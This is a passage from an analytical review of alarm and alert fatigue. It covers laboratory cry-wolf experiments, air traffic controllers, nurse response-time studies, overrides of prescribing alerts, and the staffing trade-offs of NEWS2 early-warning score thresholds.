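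People may also struggle to use figures on an alarm's accuracy. In *Preferences for Warning Signal Quality*, Ugarov et al. (2026) told participants how likely a bad event was and how often a warning would miss it or give a false alarm, then asked what they would pay for the warning. The amounts were only weakly related to what the warning was worth. A hospital should not expect staff to work out how far to trust a score from a poster showing its sensitivity and specificity.

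Explaining why false alarms happen is an older idea, and Breznitz devoted a chapter to attempts to restore credibility this way. Even a good explanation would not change the PPV, but it might help nurses tell which alarms deserve more trust. For instance, a nurse might learn that a certain alarm is usually false while a patient is brushing their teeth.

When people cannot check whether an alarm is true and a miss would be very harmful, Manzey and colleagues recommend requiring them to respond to every alarm, as airlines require pilots to do with collision warnings. This removes the temptation to match their response rate to the alarm's reliability, if they have time to follow the rule.

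### From students to air traffic controllers

The experiments show that false alarms can cause people to respond less, but the effect could be considerably larger or smaller on a ward. Dixon et al. and Manzey et al. tested students for about an hour or less, with a few points or euros at stake. The students usually responded with a click or a key press. Nurses have much stronger reasons to respond, since a patient could die, and they may be better at recognising which alarms are real. But they also hear alarms for years, and answering one can take several minutes.

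The lowest PPV in these experiments was 10%. This is close to the share of alarms that were actionable in the intensive care unit Bonafide and colleagues studied, but about ten times the share on the general ward. Measurements of nurses' own response times are therefore needed alongside these results.

Air traffic controllers offer one test of whether the cry-wolf effect appears among trained people with lives at stake. Their computers sound a conflict alert when two aircraft seem likely to come too close together. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records of 497 alerts at five American facilities and counted a response if an aircraft changed course. They found that 47% of the alerts were false.

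Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore real alerts or respond to them late, and aircraft there did not come too close more often. The controllers often acted before the alert sounded because they were already watching the aircraft on their screens. An alert mainly confirmed what they knew, so they had less need to trust it. They could also check any alert immediately, like the students who could inspect a container.

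These results contradict the laboratory experiments less than they appear to. About 53% of the alerts were real, and Getty and colleagues' participants mostly responded quickly at any PPV of 39% or more, so the experiments would predict only a small cry-wolf effect at this level. Only a strong relationship would be detectable with five facilities, and the facilities may have differed in traffic or staffing as well as in false alerts.

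Other records show that controllers leave many alerts unanswered, but this alone is not evidence of distrust. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most alerts got no response, and many of them were very brief. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings were nuisances at facilities handling aircraft between airports. They based the estimate partly on whether controllers responded, so an alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have been counted as a nuisance, which would hide evidence of a cry-wolf effect.

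A stricter test would use alerts that are nearly always false, like those on a hospital ward. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) describes such a system in West Africa, where experts classified 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months as false. But with only two real alerts in that time, response rates would be almost impossible to measure.

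Similarly, *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found that the actual share of false tornado warnings in a county did not predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and their estimates were unrelated to the true rate in their county. People who don't know how often warnings are false have little reason to trust them less. Nurses hear far more alarms than residents hear tornado warnings, and usually find out within minutes whether a patient needed help, so they have much more opportunity to learn that most alarms need no action.

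## Observations and surveys of clinicians responding to alarms

Researchers have filmed nurses at work on real wards, collected time records from the monitors and handed out questionnaires to find out how nurses respond to alarms. Much of this research is about whether nurses respond more slowly after many nonactionable alarms.

### Response times on film

For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues filmed 36 nurses in intensive care and on a general ward. The monitors gave 5,070 alarms in 210 hours. For potentially critical alarms that sounded while no clinician was in the room, they measured how long the nurse took to walk in or look through a door or window. The median response time was 3.3 minutes in intensive care and 9.8 minutes on the ward.

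They then counted the nonactionable alarms that the same child's monitor had given in the previous two hours. The cameras had to run for two hours before this count was complete, which left 647 alarms for the comparison:

| Nonactionable alarms in the past two hours | Alarms timed | Median response (minutes) | Time by which nurses had answered 75% (minutes) | Modelled response time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
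| Intensive care: 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 | 8.0 | 2.8 |
| Intensive care: 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 | 17.8 | 5.3 |
| Intensive care: 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 | 28.4 | 8.5 |
| Ward: 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 7.7 |
| Ward: 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 11.5 |
| Ward: 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 | 57.6 | 15.6 |

The modelled response time tripled in intensive care and doubled on the ward between the lowest-count and highest-count groups. Both increases were statistically significant, but the differences between the middle and highest groups were not.

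The modelled times simplify the ward result. The median response was slightly faster in the group with the most nonactionable alarms (8.3 minutes) than in the group with the fewest (9.8 minutes). But the slowest quarter of responses took about 58 minutes or longer in the first group, compared with about 18 minutes or longer in the second. One or two long absences by a nurse could account for much of this difference, because every alarm that sounds before the nurse returns adds another long response time.

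The sample was too small for Bonafide and colleagues to adjust for differences between nurses or patients. A nurse busy with another child may leave a loose sensor sounding, which adds nonactionable alarms, and being busy also delays the nurse's next response. A child with a long-term lung disease may set off many alarms that the nurse expects. In either case, response times would rise with the number of nonactionable alarms even if those alarms had no effect on the nurse. Filming may also have changed behaviour, and four of the 36 nurses said they had responded faster because of the cameras.

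Bonafide and colleagues knew of only one earlier study that linked alarm exposure to response time, by Voepel-Lewis and colleagues (2013). It used time records from a notification system to study low-oxygen alarms in adults after orthopaedic surgery. Nurses took significantly longer to respond to alarms from the quarter of patients who had the most alarms. This makes the pattern less likely to be specific to one children's hospital, but it is still a correlation between frequent alarms and slow responses.

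### A larger study with a different result

Bonafide's group filmed again between July 2014 and November 2015, recording 100 children and 38 nurses on a medical unit, enough to adjust for other influences. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 were actionable, or about one in 235 (summarised in Healio, *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition*, 2017).

After adjustment, the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours no longer predicted how quickly nurses responded. Several other things did:

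| Faster responses | Minutes | Slower responses | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal heart rhythm | 1.2 | Any other alarm | 10.4 |
| Nurse has one patient | 3.5 | Nurse has more than two patients | 10.6 |
| Nurse has under a year's experience | 4.4 | Nurse has a year or more | 8.8 |
| Child is on the complex care service | 5.3 | Child is on another service | 11.1 |
| Earlier alarms from the child needed action | 5.5 | Earlier alarms did not | 10.7 |
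| No family in the room | 6.3 | Family in the room | 11.7 |

Responses also became slightly slower with each hour of the nurse's shift, according to Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*

Workload is a plausible explanation for the 2015 result. Nurses with one patient responded to alarms in a third of the time taken by nurses with more than two, and the 2015 model did not include the number of patients per nurse. But the 2017 study did not cover intensive care, where median response times had risen most steeply with the number of needless alarms. It therefore casts more doubt on the ward finding than on the intensive care one.

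### Fatigue or triage

The 2017 study tested only the effect of alarms in the previous two hours, so it does not show that these nurses were unaffected by alarm fatigue. Only one alarm in 235 was actionable, so a nurse who had worked on the unit for a year would already know that almost every alarm needs no action, and fifty more needless alarms in a morning would hardly change that belief. Fatigue that had built up over months could affect every response without varying from one two-hour period to the next.

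Nurses in their first year responded twice as fast as more experienced nurses, which fits the explanation that years of needless alarms slow people down. But new nurses may also respond faster because they are more anxious or less able to tell which alarms matter. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same nurses from their first weeks and compare units with different alarm rates.

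Nurses also responded faster to children whose earlier alarms had needed action. The laboratory work on unreliable alarms would predict this, because a nurse who has just treated a child after an alarm has reason to believe the next one. But the faster responses could equally reflect how ill the children were.

Bonafide and colleagues favour triage as the explanation. They suggest that nurses decide which patient to see first by using rules of thumb to judge how likely an alarm is to mean a life-threatening condition, Healio reports. Most of the results fit this explanation. Nurses came fastest to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and they came sooner when no relative was there to call for help.

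The strongest evidence for skilled triage is that nurses answered the actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Children's Hospital of Philadelphia interprets this as a sign that they were very good at predicting which alarms would be important. However, there were at most 50 such alarms, and if the average is a median, like the other response times, nurses could have taken more than a minute to answer nearly half of them.

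The 2015 study's classification of alarms may also exaggerate the nurses' skill, because it depended partly on what staff did after the alarm. A nurse who arrives in 30 seconds may find a child with low oxygen and treat the child. If the nurse arrives after ten minutes and the child has recovered, there is nothing to treat, and reviewers might label the same alarm nonactionable. Reviewers could correct for this only if they recognised from the film that the child had needed help.

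Triage and alarm fatigue can also be the same behaviour. If a nurse has learned from needless alarms that a certain alarm is rarely urgent, and so finishes giving another child's medicine before responding, the delay meets the usual behavioural definition of alarm fatigue, though it may still be the best decision for both children. The delay is dangerous when the alarm is real, and 50 actionable alarms are too few to show how often that happens.

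Nurses' explanations support the view that they triage alarms. For *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), researchers accompanied nine nurses on a 48-bed unit and recorded 207 responses to alarms. When nurses heard an alarm from outside the room, they decided 67% of the time not to respond without further assessment. The most common reason was that something about the situation reassured them, such as a medical team already in the room. Nurses judged treatment necessary in only 14 of the 207 cases.

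These nurses were explaining themselves to an observer, which may have encouraged them to find a good reason for staying where they were. They could also give reasons only for alarms they had noticed, so asking them about their decisions cannot reveal the most worrying form of fatigue, in which nurses no longer hear an alarm.

### Newborn intensive care

Nurses in a Dutch newborn unit did not respond to most critical alarms within 90 seconds. Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied ten babies in private rooms for a total of 2,369 hours. A small camera on each monitor photographed the door every five seconds. The monitors gave 5,967 critical alarms, all of which also went to the nurses' handheld devices.

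When no nurse was in the room, one came within 90 seconds for 26% of the alarms. The odds of a response within 90 seconds were 47% higher for slow heart rate alarms than for low-oxygen alarms, and 65% lower for ventilator alarms than for low-oxygen alarms. Nurses responded faster to babies who were unstable and more slowly to those with chronic illnesses.

Nurses were also more likely to come if the alarm continued, with the odds rising by 15% for every extra 20 seconds. Waiting to see whether an alarm continues is a reasonable way to avoid wasted trips. The median low-oxygen alarm lasted ten seconds, while nurses who came within 90 seconds typically took 55 seconds, so many alarms would have stopped before anyone arrived.

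Waiting can be risky for these patients, though. Joshi and colleagues cite research linking low-oxygen episodes of more than a minute in very premature babies to death and disability by 18 months. A nurse who waits to see whether an alarm will stop uses up part of that minute. Their study did not test whether waiting harmed the babies or report how long the other 74% of alarms went without a response.

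Joshi and colleagues also surveyed the unit's nurses, and 56 of 62 replied. Only 23% said they responded to a critical alarm by going straight to the room, which is close to the 26% seen on film. The nurses considered most critical alarms relevant and did not feel they received more alarms than they could handle. More than half wanted to see the patient's waveforms on their handheld devices, which would let them check an alarm without walking to the room.

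### Busy emergency departments and a simulated ward

More recent evidence comes from the three Swedish emergency departments where Johansson and colleagues counted alarms. The monitors recorded when someone pressed a button to confirm each alarm. The median time to confirmation was 11 seconds for the most severe alarms and 132 seconds for less severe ones.

Staff took longer to confirm alarms when there were more of them, but for severe alarms the difference was tiny. The median time to confirm a severe alarm rose by one second for every 128 additional alarms an hour. For less severe alarms, it rose by one second for every 4.8. Technical alarms alone increased from about 100 an hour at 5 a.m. to 350 in the afternoon. If the relationship is linear, those 250 extra alarms would delay confirmation by two seconds for a severe alarm and 52 seconds for a less severe one.

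Johansson and colleagues' findings suggest that staff prioritized the most important alarms. But staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, and busy hours bring more patients as well as more alarms. The researchers also could not tell which alarms were real.

Of the 20 staff interviewed, some thought the number of alarms delayed responses to clinical alarms in general, while others believed that colleagues still reacted quickly to severe ones. Almost all said that the whole team was responsible for alarms. A doctor with ten years' experience said this could mean that nobody reacted, because each person thought the alarm was someone else's problem. The nurse at UMass Memorial gave investigators a similar explanation after the 2010 death.

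Some observers have judged the quality of responses instead of their speed. According to *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, intensive care nurses responded ineffectively to 61.1% of alarms before they received an alarm-management manual. Ineffective responses included ignoring an alarm, answering it late, and silencing it without investigating the cause. Responses were classified by what the nurse did, not by whether the alarm was real, so a nurse who correctly ignored a false alarm could be classified the same way as one who ignored an emergency.

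*Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings* describes a simulation in which 30 nurses and nursing assistants looked after three mannequins, one of them connected to a monitor. Half the participants received 18 alarms, eight of which needed action. The other half received the same eight but only three of the ten that needed no action. The first group addressed 69% of its alarms and the second group 87%. The second group also reported a lower workload.

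The higher response rate with fewer alarms doesn't establish that people became more responsive. On average, they answered about 12.4 of 18 alarms in the longer sequence and 9.5 of 11 in the shorter one. If everyone answered all eight alarms that needed action, they also answered 44% of the needless alarms in the longer sequence and 51% in the shorter one, which is nearly the same. Most of the improvement could therefore come from removing alarms that people were right to skip. That would not so easily explain the fall in errors, from 9.5% to 2.6% of the alarms addressed, unless most of the errors involved needless alarms.

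### What nurses say in surveys

*Nurses' Perceptions and Practices Toward Clinical Alarms* (Sowan, Tarriela and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of two national surveys in the United States. The Healthcare Technology Foundation surveyed more than 1,300 clinicians and other hospital staff in 2005–06, then repeated the survey with 4,278 people in 2011. Both times, 78% agreed that nuisance alarms reduce trust and cause caregivers to turn alarms off inappropriately, a figure that needs careful interpretation.

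The statement is about caregivers in general, so the 78% of respondents who agreed with it had not necessarily turned off an alarm themselves. They could have agreed after seeing one colleague do it or reading about it. The statement also combines two claims, and someone who believed only that nuisance alarms reduce trust might still have agreed. The surveys show that staff consider disabling alarms a familiar problem, which fits the 36 cases in the Joint Commission's reports, but they don't measure how often it happens.

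Sowan and colleagues gave an adapted version of the survey to all 39 nurses in one Texas intensive care unit, two and a half months after the unit installed new monitors. Almost all (98%) agreed with the statement about trust and disabling alarms. Only 34% thought staff responded quickly to alarms, compared with 66% in the 2011 national survey. One nurse had watched several colleagues sit at the desk and listen to alarms without responding.

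The new monitors probably explain some of the discontent. Only 2% of the nurses thought that newer systems had solved most of their earlier problems, and several complained that the monitors were hard to use. The answers were also partly inconsistent, since 95% said that nuisance alarms were frequent but 49% agreed that nearly all alarms were actionable. The survey defined actionable as requiring the nurse "to respond and take an action", and some nurses may have counted walking over to silence the alarm.

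Questionnaires designed to measure alarm fatigue itself have deeper problems, because some of their items may not measure fatigue. Seok, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Degree of Alarm Fatigue and Mental Workload of Hospital Nurses*, surveyed 90 intensive care nurses at a hospital in Seoul and found an average alarm fatigue score of 28.6 out of 44. The highest-scoring item was about how often nurses hear noise on the ward, which measures exposure to noise and not its effect. Another item counts nurses as more fatigued if they seldom adjust alarm limits, though they could also lack the time or training to do so.

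In Seoul, Cronbach's alpha, which measures how consistently the items in a questionnaire vary together, was 0.66, below the usual minimum of 0.7 and far below the 0.91 that the scale's developers had reported. Scores did not correlate significantly with mental workload. They were higher among nurses who already knew the term "alarm fatigue", so learning the term may affect how nurses describe their work.

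The nurses in Seoul scored high for fatigue but said they regularly adjusted alarm limits and distinguished urgent alarms from less urgent ones. Seok and colleagues suggest that professional responsibility may keep nurses alert despite their fatigue, but acknowledge that nurses may have chosen the answers they thought were correct. The Dutch nurses reported no overload, yet they reached only a quarter of critical alarms within 90 seconds. A hospital that relied on questionnaires might therefore worry about one group and overlook the other without knowing which was missing real emergencies.

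Surveys and video studies can give opposite results. Many of the Dutch nurses said they responded faster when parents were in the room, but the nurses filmed in Philadelphia took nearly twice as long to respond when family were there. The hospitals may have different customs. Even so, nurses may not be able to report accurately everything that influences their response times.

### Overriding prescribing alerts

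Electronic prescribing offers a closer equivalent to rubber-stamping than bedside alarms do. When a doctor orders a drug, the software may warn that it interacts with another of the patient's drugs or that the patient is allergic to it. The doctor can change the order or override the alert with a click, whether or not they have read it. This is much like approving an AI agent's request, except that the doctor has already thought about the prescription, while the user of an agent may be seeing the proposed action for the first time.

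Clinicians override most of these alerts. Ancker and colleagues cite override rates of 49 to 96% from earlier work. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a Saudi hospital overrode 92.2% of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts in 2020. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that clinicians can get so used to overriding alerts that they also miss the ones that could prevent harm.

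A high override rate does not prove that doctors have this habit. In the Saudi hospital, the most common reason doctors gave for an override was that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%), and the second was that they would adjust the dose as recommended (27.1%). If those reasons were sincere, most of the overrides came from doctors who intended to follow the advice and still prescribe the drug. But choosing a reason from a list can also become automatic. To learn whether the doctors meant what they selected, researchers would need to check whether they later ordered the blood tests or changed the doses.

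Some alerts keep clinicians' attention. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers an alert about giving common painkillers to patients who break them down slowly because of their genes. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. The rate was 60% in both 2020 and 2024, with no sign of a decline.

Clinicians accepted 40% of the alerts for patients who had taken such a painkiller before, and the study's totals imply that they accepted 96% for those who had not. A doctor may reasonably discount a warning about a drug the patient has already taken without trouble. The alert was also rare, at between 232 and 612 a year, so its high acceptance rate could be due to its relevance, its rarity or both.

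### Overload or desensitization

Ancker and colleagues investigated why clinicians override alerts, using three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at health centres in and around New York. The records included about 1.27 million reminders, such as prompts to give a vaccine, and 326,000 drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders, and acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%.

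The number of patients and visits made no difference to acceptance, although clinicians with more work or more complicated work should have accepted fewer alerts if overload was the cause. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely in relative terms to accept any given reminder, so a clinician who accepted 20% would be expected to accept 14%. Each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year was associated with a further 10% reduction.

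The effect of repeats is as consistent with distrust as with overload, since a clinician may skip a repeated reminder because the last one was useless or because there are too many to read. Ancker and colleagues used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because they had more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of their reminders, which is evidence against a simple overload explanation.

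The comparison is also between different clinicians rather than between the same clinician's busy and quiet days, so those who received more reminders per visit may have had patients for whom the reminders were less suitable. Ancker and colleagues cite a review that found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, but they also cite a study in which experts judged which overrides of drug-interaction alerts were inappropriate. In that study, the only factor associated with an inappropriate override was the number of noncritical alerts that had appeared at the same time. This is better evidence of harm than an override rate because it concerns alerts that clinicians should have heeded.

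To test for desensitization, Ancker and colleagues looked at whether clinicians accepted a new reminder less often as they got used to it. Only six new reminders had enough data. Acceptance of one, a flu vaccine reminder for older patients, peaked early and then dropped, probably because more patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere as the season went on. The other five showed no such pattern.

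This is evidence against the idea that clinicians respond less to a particular alert as it is repeated, but it comes from only six reminders. It also doesn't test whether clinicians become desensitized to reminders in general. These clinicians typically received over 4,000 reminders a year, so they may have stopped paying much attention to them long before the new ones arrived. In another study that Ancker and colleagues cite, the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

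Clinicians who overrode a drug alert had a 99.9% chance of overriding a repeat for the same patient, compared with 58.4% for those who had accepted it the first time. They may have overridden the repeats without thinking, or they may have made the same sensible decision again. A simulation by van der Sijs and colleagues, which Ancker and colleagues also describe, provides better evidence that clinicians act without thinking. Under time pressure, they mishandled some drug alerts by responding automatically.

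Researchers have not agreed on how to measure alert fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found that only one gave a measurable definition of it. That definition used the number of alerts, which is a possible cause of fatigue rather than a response to it. Ten of the reviews reported override rates, but only three reported whether the overrides were appropriate.

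Ray and colleagues propose a stricter measure of fatigue, based on a sustained fall in the rate of appropriate responses from an established baseline, after accounting for other influences. This would avoid blaming clinicians for overriding useless alerts, but nobody has validated it yet. It can detect fatigue only if clinicians were not already fatigued at baseline. At the New York health centres, where clinicians accepted fewer than one drug alert in a hundred, there may have been little room for a fall.

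## Hospital records: what each early-warning cut-off catches and costs

A more sensitive threshold can add many alerts for each extra patient it finds, and hospitals can measure this trade-off using electronic records. Researchers use stored vital signs to work out which early-warning scores would have triggered an alert at each cut-off, then check which patients died or went to intensive care soon afterwards. Because staff don't have to answer any extra alerts, these studies can cover hundreds of thousands of scores.

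### Nine months of scores in Birmingham

Pankhurst, Sapey and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of NEWS2 response thresholds in a retrospective observational study*, used the records of all 100,362 admissions to a large hospital in Birmingham, England, between November 2018 and July 2019. They defined an event as death or an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. The main analysis used only each patient's first score of the day so that very ill patients, whom staff measure more often, would not dominate the results. It excluded patients with a decision against resuscitation, patients already in intensive care, and the first day of planned admissions. Of the remaining 258,678 scores, only 580 (0.22%) came before an event.

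| NEWS2 cut-off | Events caught, out of 580 | Sensitivity | Alerts per 100 patients per day | NNE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 383 | 66% | 20.8 | 141 |
| 5 or more | 268 | 46% | 5.3 | 52 |
| 7 or more | 153 | 26% | 1.5 | 25 |

At a cut-off of 5, the national threshold for an urgent review, the first score of the day missed more than half of the events, and staff would have examined 52 patients for each event they caught. The invented cut-off A had the same alert rate and almost the same specificity, but an NNE of only 18. Birmingham's NNE was higher mainly because events there were less than half as common.

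Lowering the cut-off from 7 to 5 catches 115 more events and adds 9,969 alerts, or 87 for each extra event. Lowering it again from 5 to 3 catches another 115 events but adds 39,920 alerts, or 347 for each extra event. By the threshold rule, a cut-off of 3 would make sense only if the benefit of one needed response were at least as great as the combined harm of about 346 needless ones.

Pankhurst and colleagues fitted a curve to the alert rates:

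Alert rate = 0.19 × e^(7.18 × sensitivity)

Here e is about 2.718 and sensitivity is a fraction, so 46% is 0.46. Each extra ten percentage points of sensitivity multiplies the alert rate by e^0.718, or 2.05, so alerts roughly double. The counts fit this pattern. Lowering the cut-off from 5 to 4 raises sensitivity from 46% to 55% and the alert rate from 5.3 to about 10. The NNE grows by only about half for each ten points. The curve is less accurate at the extremes. For a cut-off of 2, which caught 78% of events, it gives 52 alerts per 100 patients, but the real number was 39.

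All these figures may make the score look worse than it is, because treatment can prevent the event that an alert predicted. Suppose 4 of every 100 patients with an alert would go to intensive care without help, and doctors' visits prevent 2 of those transfers. The records will show an NNE of 50, though 1 alert in 25 was correct. Birmingham's alerts still came from an older score during the study, and Pankhurst and colleagues argue that this kept the problem small. But the older score also used vital signs, so many patients with a high NEWS2 score would have had a visit anyway.

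### From alerts to staff

To turn alerts into staff, Pankhurst and colleagues assumed that each response takes one hour and that a full-time clinician works 1,760 hours a year. At a cut-off of 5, the first score of the day produces 5.3 alerts per 100 patients. That comes to about 1,930 hours a year, or 1.1 clinicians. On a real ward any score can trigger an alert, not just the first of the day, and the need is then much greater:

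| NEWS2 cut-off | Clinicians per 100 beds: first score of the day only | One response per patient per day, based on the highest score | Every score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 4.3 | 8.2 | 24.4 |
| 5 or more | 1.1 | 2.6 | 7.8 |
| 7 or more | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 |

Staff recorded an average of 4.5 scores per patient per day, but counting them all raises the number of alerts sevenfold, from 5.3 to 37.6 per 100 patients. Alerts rise more than the number of scores because the sickest patients are measured more often and score higher. On any given day, 12.3% of patients reached a score of 5 at least once, and they produced about three alerts each. NEWS2's rules could raise the number further, because a score of 5 requires hourly measurements and each one can trigger another alert.

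Nobody timed these responses. The one-hour figure comes from a study of a rapid response team on a Dutch surgical ward, and the team's skills were closer to those NEWS2 requires at a score of 7 than at 5. A repeat visit to a patient the same doctor saw two hours earlier might take five minutes. If the average response took 20 minutes, answering every alert at a cut-off of 5 would require 2.6 clinicians per 100 beds instead of 7.8.

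However, the model leaves out the time nurses spend taking the extra measurements. *Real-world implementation of the National Early Warning Score-2* (Gonem, Lemberger and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate of five minutes for each set of vital signs. At that rate, hourly measurements take two hours of nursing time per patient per day.

Pankhurst and colleagues concluded that they would not support using a cut-off of 5 for all inpatients at their hospital. Ward rounds and worried nurses also find deteriorating patients, and those checks need the same staff. This is a good argument against answering every alert, but the figures of 46% and 7.8 clinicians shouldn't be paired. Staff who answered every alert would catch more than 46% of events, because they would also catch patients whose first score of the day was low but who scored high later.

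### Calling a doctor for one extreme sign

Records from Portsmouth suggest how many more. In 2015, Jarvis, Kovacs and colleagues, in *Aggregate National Early Warning Score (NEWS) values are more important*, examined 942,887 sets of vital signs from 45,678 hospital stays. They tested the rule in the original NEWS that staff should call a doctor for a total of 5 or for any single vital sign scoring 3:

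| | Total of 5 or more | Total of 5 or more, or any single 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Calls to a doctor per day | 220 | 307 |
| Events caught per day | 2.99 | 3.08 |
| Share of events caught | 93.6% | 96.3% |

The single-sign rule adds 87 calls a day and catches one more event about every 11 days. Each extra event therefore takes roughly 1,000 calls, compared with 74 calls per event when only the total score triggers a call. Jarvis and colleagues concluded that the Royal College of Physicians should review its guidance, and the College downgraded the single-sign trigger in 2017. Like the Birmingham staffing figures, these call counts are calculated, because the hospital's policy at the time required a call only for a total of 6 or more, and never for a single 3.

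The rule also ranks some patients in the wrong order. The risk of an event roughly doubled with each extra point on the total, so a patient with a total of 5 had about four times the risk of a patient whose only abnormal sign scored 3. Both would have triggered the same call. A patient whose smaller abnormalities totalled 4 would have triggered no call, though their risk was probably a little higher than that of the patient with the single 3.

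Jarvis and colleagues accept that a single extreme sign can mean the patient is about to die, whatever the total score, but they argue that NEWS gives 3 points too easily. A breathing rate of 25 scores 3, the same as a rate of 45. They suggest setting a separate, more extreme limit for each sign, or monitoring the patient more closely without calling the doctor. In their data, only a temperature of 35.0°C or below carried a significantly higher risk than a total of 5, and only for cardiac arrest.

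Treatment may have hidden some of the danger here too. Portsmouth encouraged staff to call for help whenever they were worried, and one alarming sign may worry people more than several mild ones. Gonem and colleagues found this pattern at a Nottingham hospital some years later. Among patients with a total of 5, a doctor urgently reviewed the patient after 6.8% of scores that included a single 3 and 2.3% of scores that did not. If Portsmouth's nurses responded the same way, the patients with a single 3 did well partly because staff came to help them. That would weaken the case against the rule, but treatment would have to have prevented a great many events to justify 1,000 calls for each one.

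Jarvis and colleagues also drew efficiency curves, which plot the share of measurements that trigger a call against the share of events caught. Each cut-off is one point on the curve, so a hospital can see how many more calls any gain in detection would require. They picked one set of vital signs at random from each stay to give every stay equal weight. In this sample, the single-sign rule raised calls from 7.5% to 11.3% of measurements and the share of events caught from 70.5% to 75.2%.

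Pimentel, Redfern and colleagues (2019), in *A comparison of the ability of the National Early Warning Score*, used efficiency curves to study the extra alerts caused by using the wrong oxygen scale. NEWS2 has a second oxygen scale for patients whose lung disease makes too much oxygen dangerous. If staff use that scale by mistake for other patients, specificity at a cut-off of 5 falls from 93.6% to 87.4% and the workload roughly doubles. This mistake can therefore have about the same effect as lowering the cut-off by a point.

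The sensitivity of a cut-off of 5 ranges from 46% to 94% across these studies:

| Hospitals | Scores counted | Event within 24 hours | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birmingham | First of each day | Death or unplanned intensive care | 46% |
| Portsmouth | One at random from each stay | Death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care | 70.5% |
| Oxford and Portsmouth | All, each counted separately | Death | 72% |
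| Portsmouth | Any in the 24 hours before the event | Death, cardiac arrest or unplanned intensive care | 93.6% |

The third row covers patients without the lung problem. Much of the range comes from how many chances the score has to catch an event. The patients also differed. In Birmingham, 943 of the 1,076 patients who died outside intensive care had a decision against resuscitation, and Pankhurst and colleagues left them out. A hospital can compare its own sensitivity with a published figure only if it counts scores and events in the same way.

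### A score for frail older patients

A better score could catch the same events with fewer alerts. *Validation and performance of a geriatric early warning score (GEWS)* (Baeyens, Haegdorens and colleagues, 2025) tested a score for frail older people on 511 patients (median age 85) in three Belgian hospitals. Compared with NEWS, GEWS uses different limits for the vital signs, gives more points the more oxygen a patient receives, and adds points for agitation and pain. The study counted only events that followed within 12 hours of a score.

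| Cut-off | Alerts per 100 patients per day | Sensitivity | NNE |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS of 5, or any single 3 | 17.1 | 36% | 3.9 |
| NEWS of 5 | 10.1 | 30% | 2.7 |
| GEWS of 5, or any single 3 | 15.0 | 40% | 3.1 |
| GEWS of 5 | 8.9 | 36% | 2.0 |

The geriatric score without the single-sign rule caught the same share of events as NEWS with the rule, but produced about half as many alerts.

The Belgian NNE of 2 isn't directly comparable with Birmingham's 52, because the two studies counted very different events. Of the 348 events in Belgium, 317 were urgent treatments, such as fluids, antibiotics or oxygen. The other 31 were deaths, transfers to intensive care or similar units, or unexpected moves to palliative care. The definition is also partly circular, because a low oxygen reading both adds points to the score and leads a doctor to give oxygen, which counts as an event. Baeyens and colleagues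 also left out measurements from 12 to 24 hours before an event and most of those after one, though a ward would still get alerts at those times.

Counting treatments as events has the advantage that an alert counts as correct when antibiotics keep the patient out of intensive care. In Birmingham, the same alert would count as false. But the two scores did not differ significantly in overall accuracy for the 31 most serious events. The study is therefore better evidence that the new score predicts who will need treatment than that it predicts who will die.

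The single-sign rule also looks less wasteful here. With NEWS, the table implies that about one in ten of the extra alerts came before an event, though the paper's text gives a much lower figure of 5 in 297 for single 3s. A doctor deciding which patients need antibiotics might keep the rule, even though the Portsmouth figures would give a cardiac arrest team reason to drop it.

### Why a high c-statistic can hide the workload

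The c-statistic measures how well a score ranks patients by risk, but it does not account for how rare events are, so a hospital cannot use it to estimate how many alerts to expect.

In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran software that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on 198,494 hospital visits and judged it by three definitions of sepsis. The c-statistic, which measures how well the software ranks patients with sepsis above those without it, was 0.94 under the definition behind American hospital quality reports and 0.89 under the definition most common in research. But at the thresholds that best balanced sensitivity and specificity, the PPV, or share of alerts that were correct, was 6.8% under the quality-report definition and 11.4% under the research definition. Staff would therefore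 check about 15 patients per case under the quality-report definition, instead of about nine. That definition covered fewer than half as many patients, and when a condition is rarer, a larger share of alerts is false.

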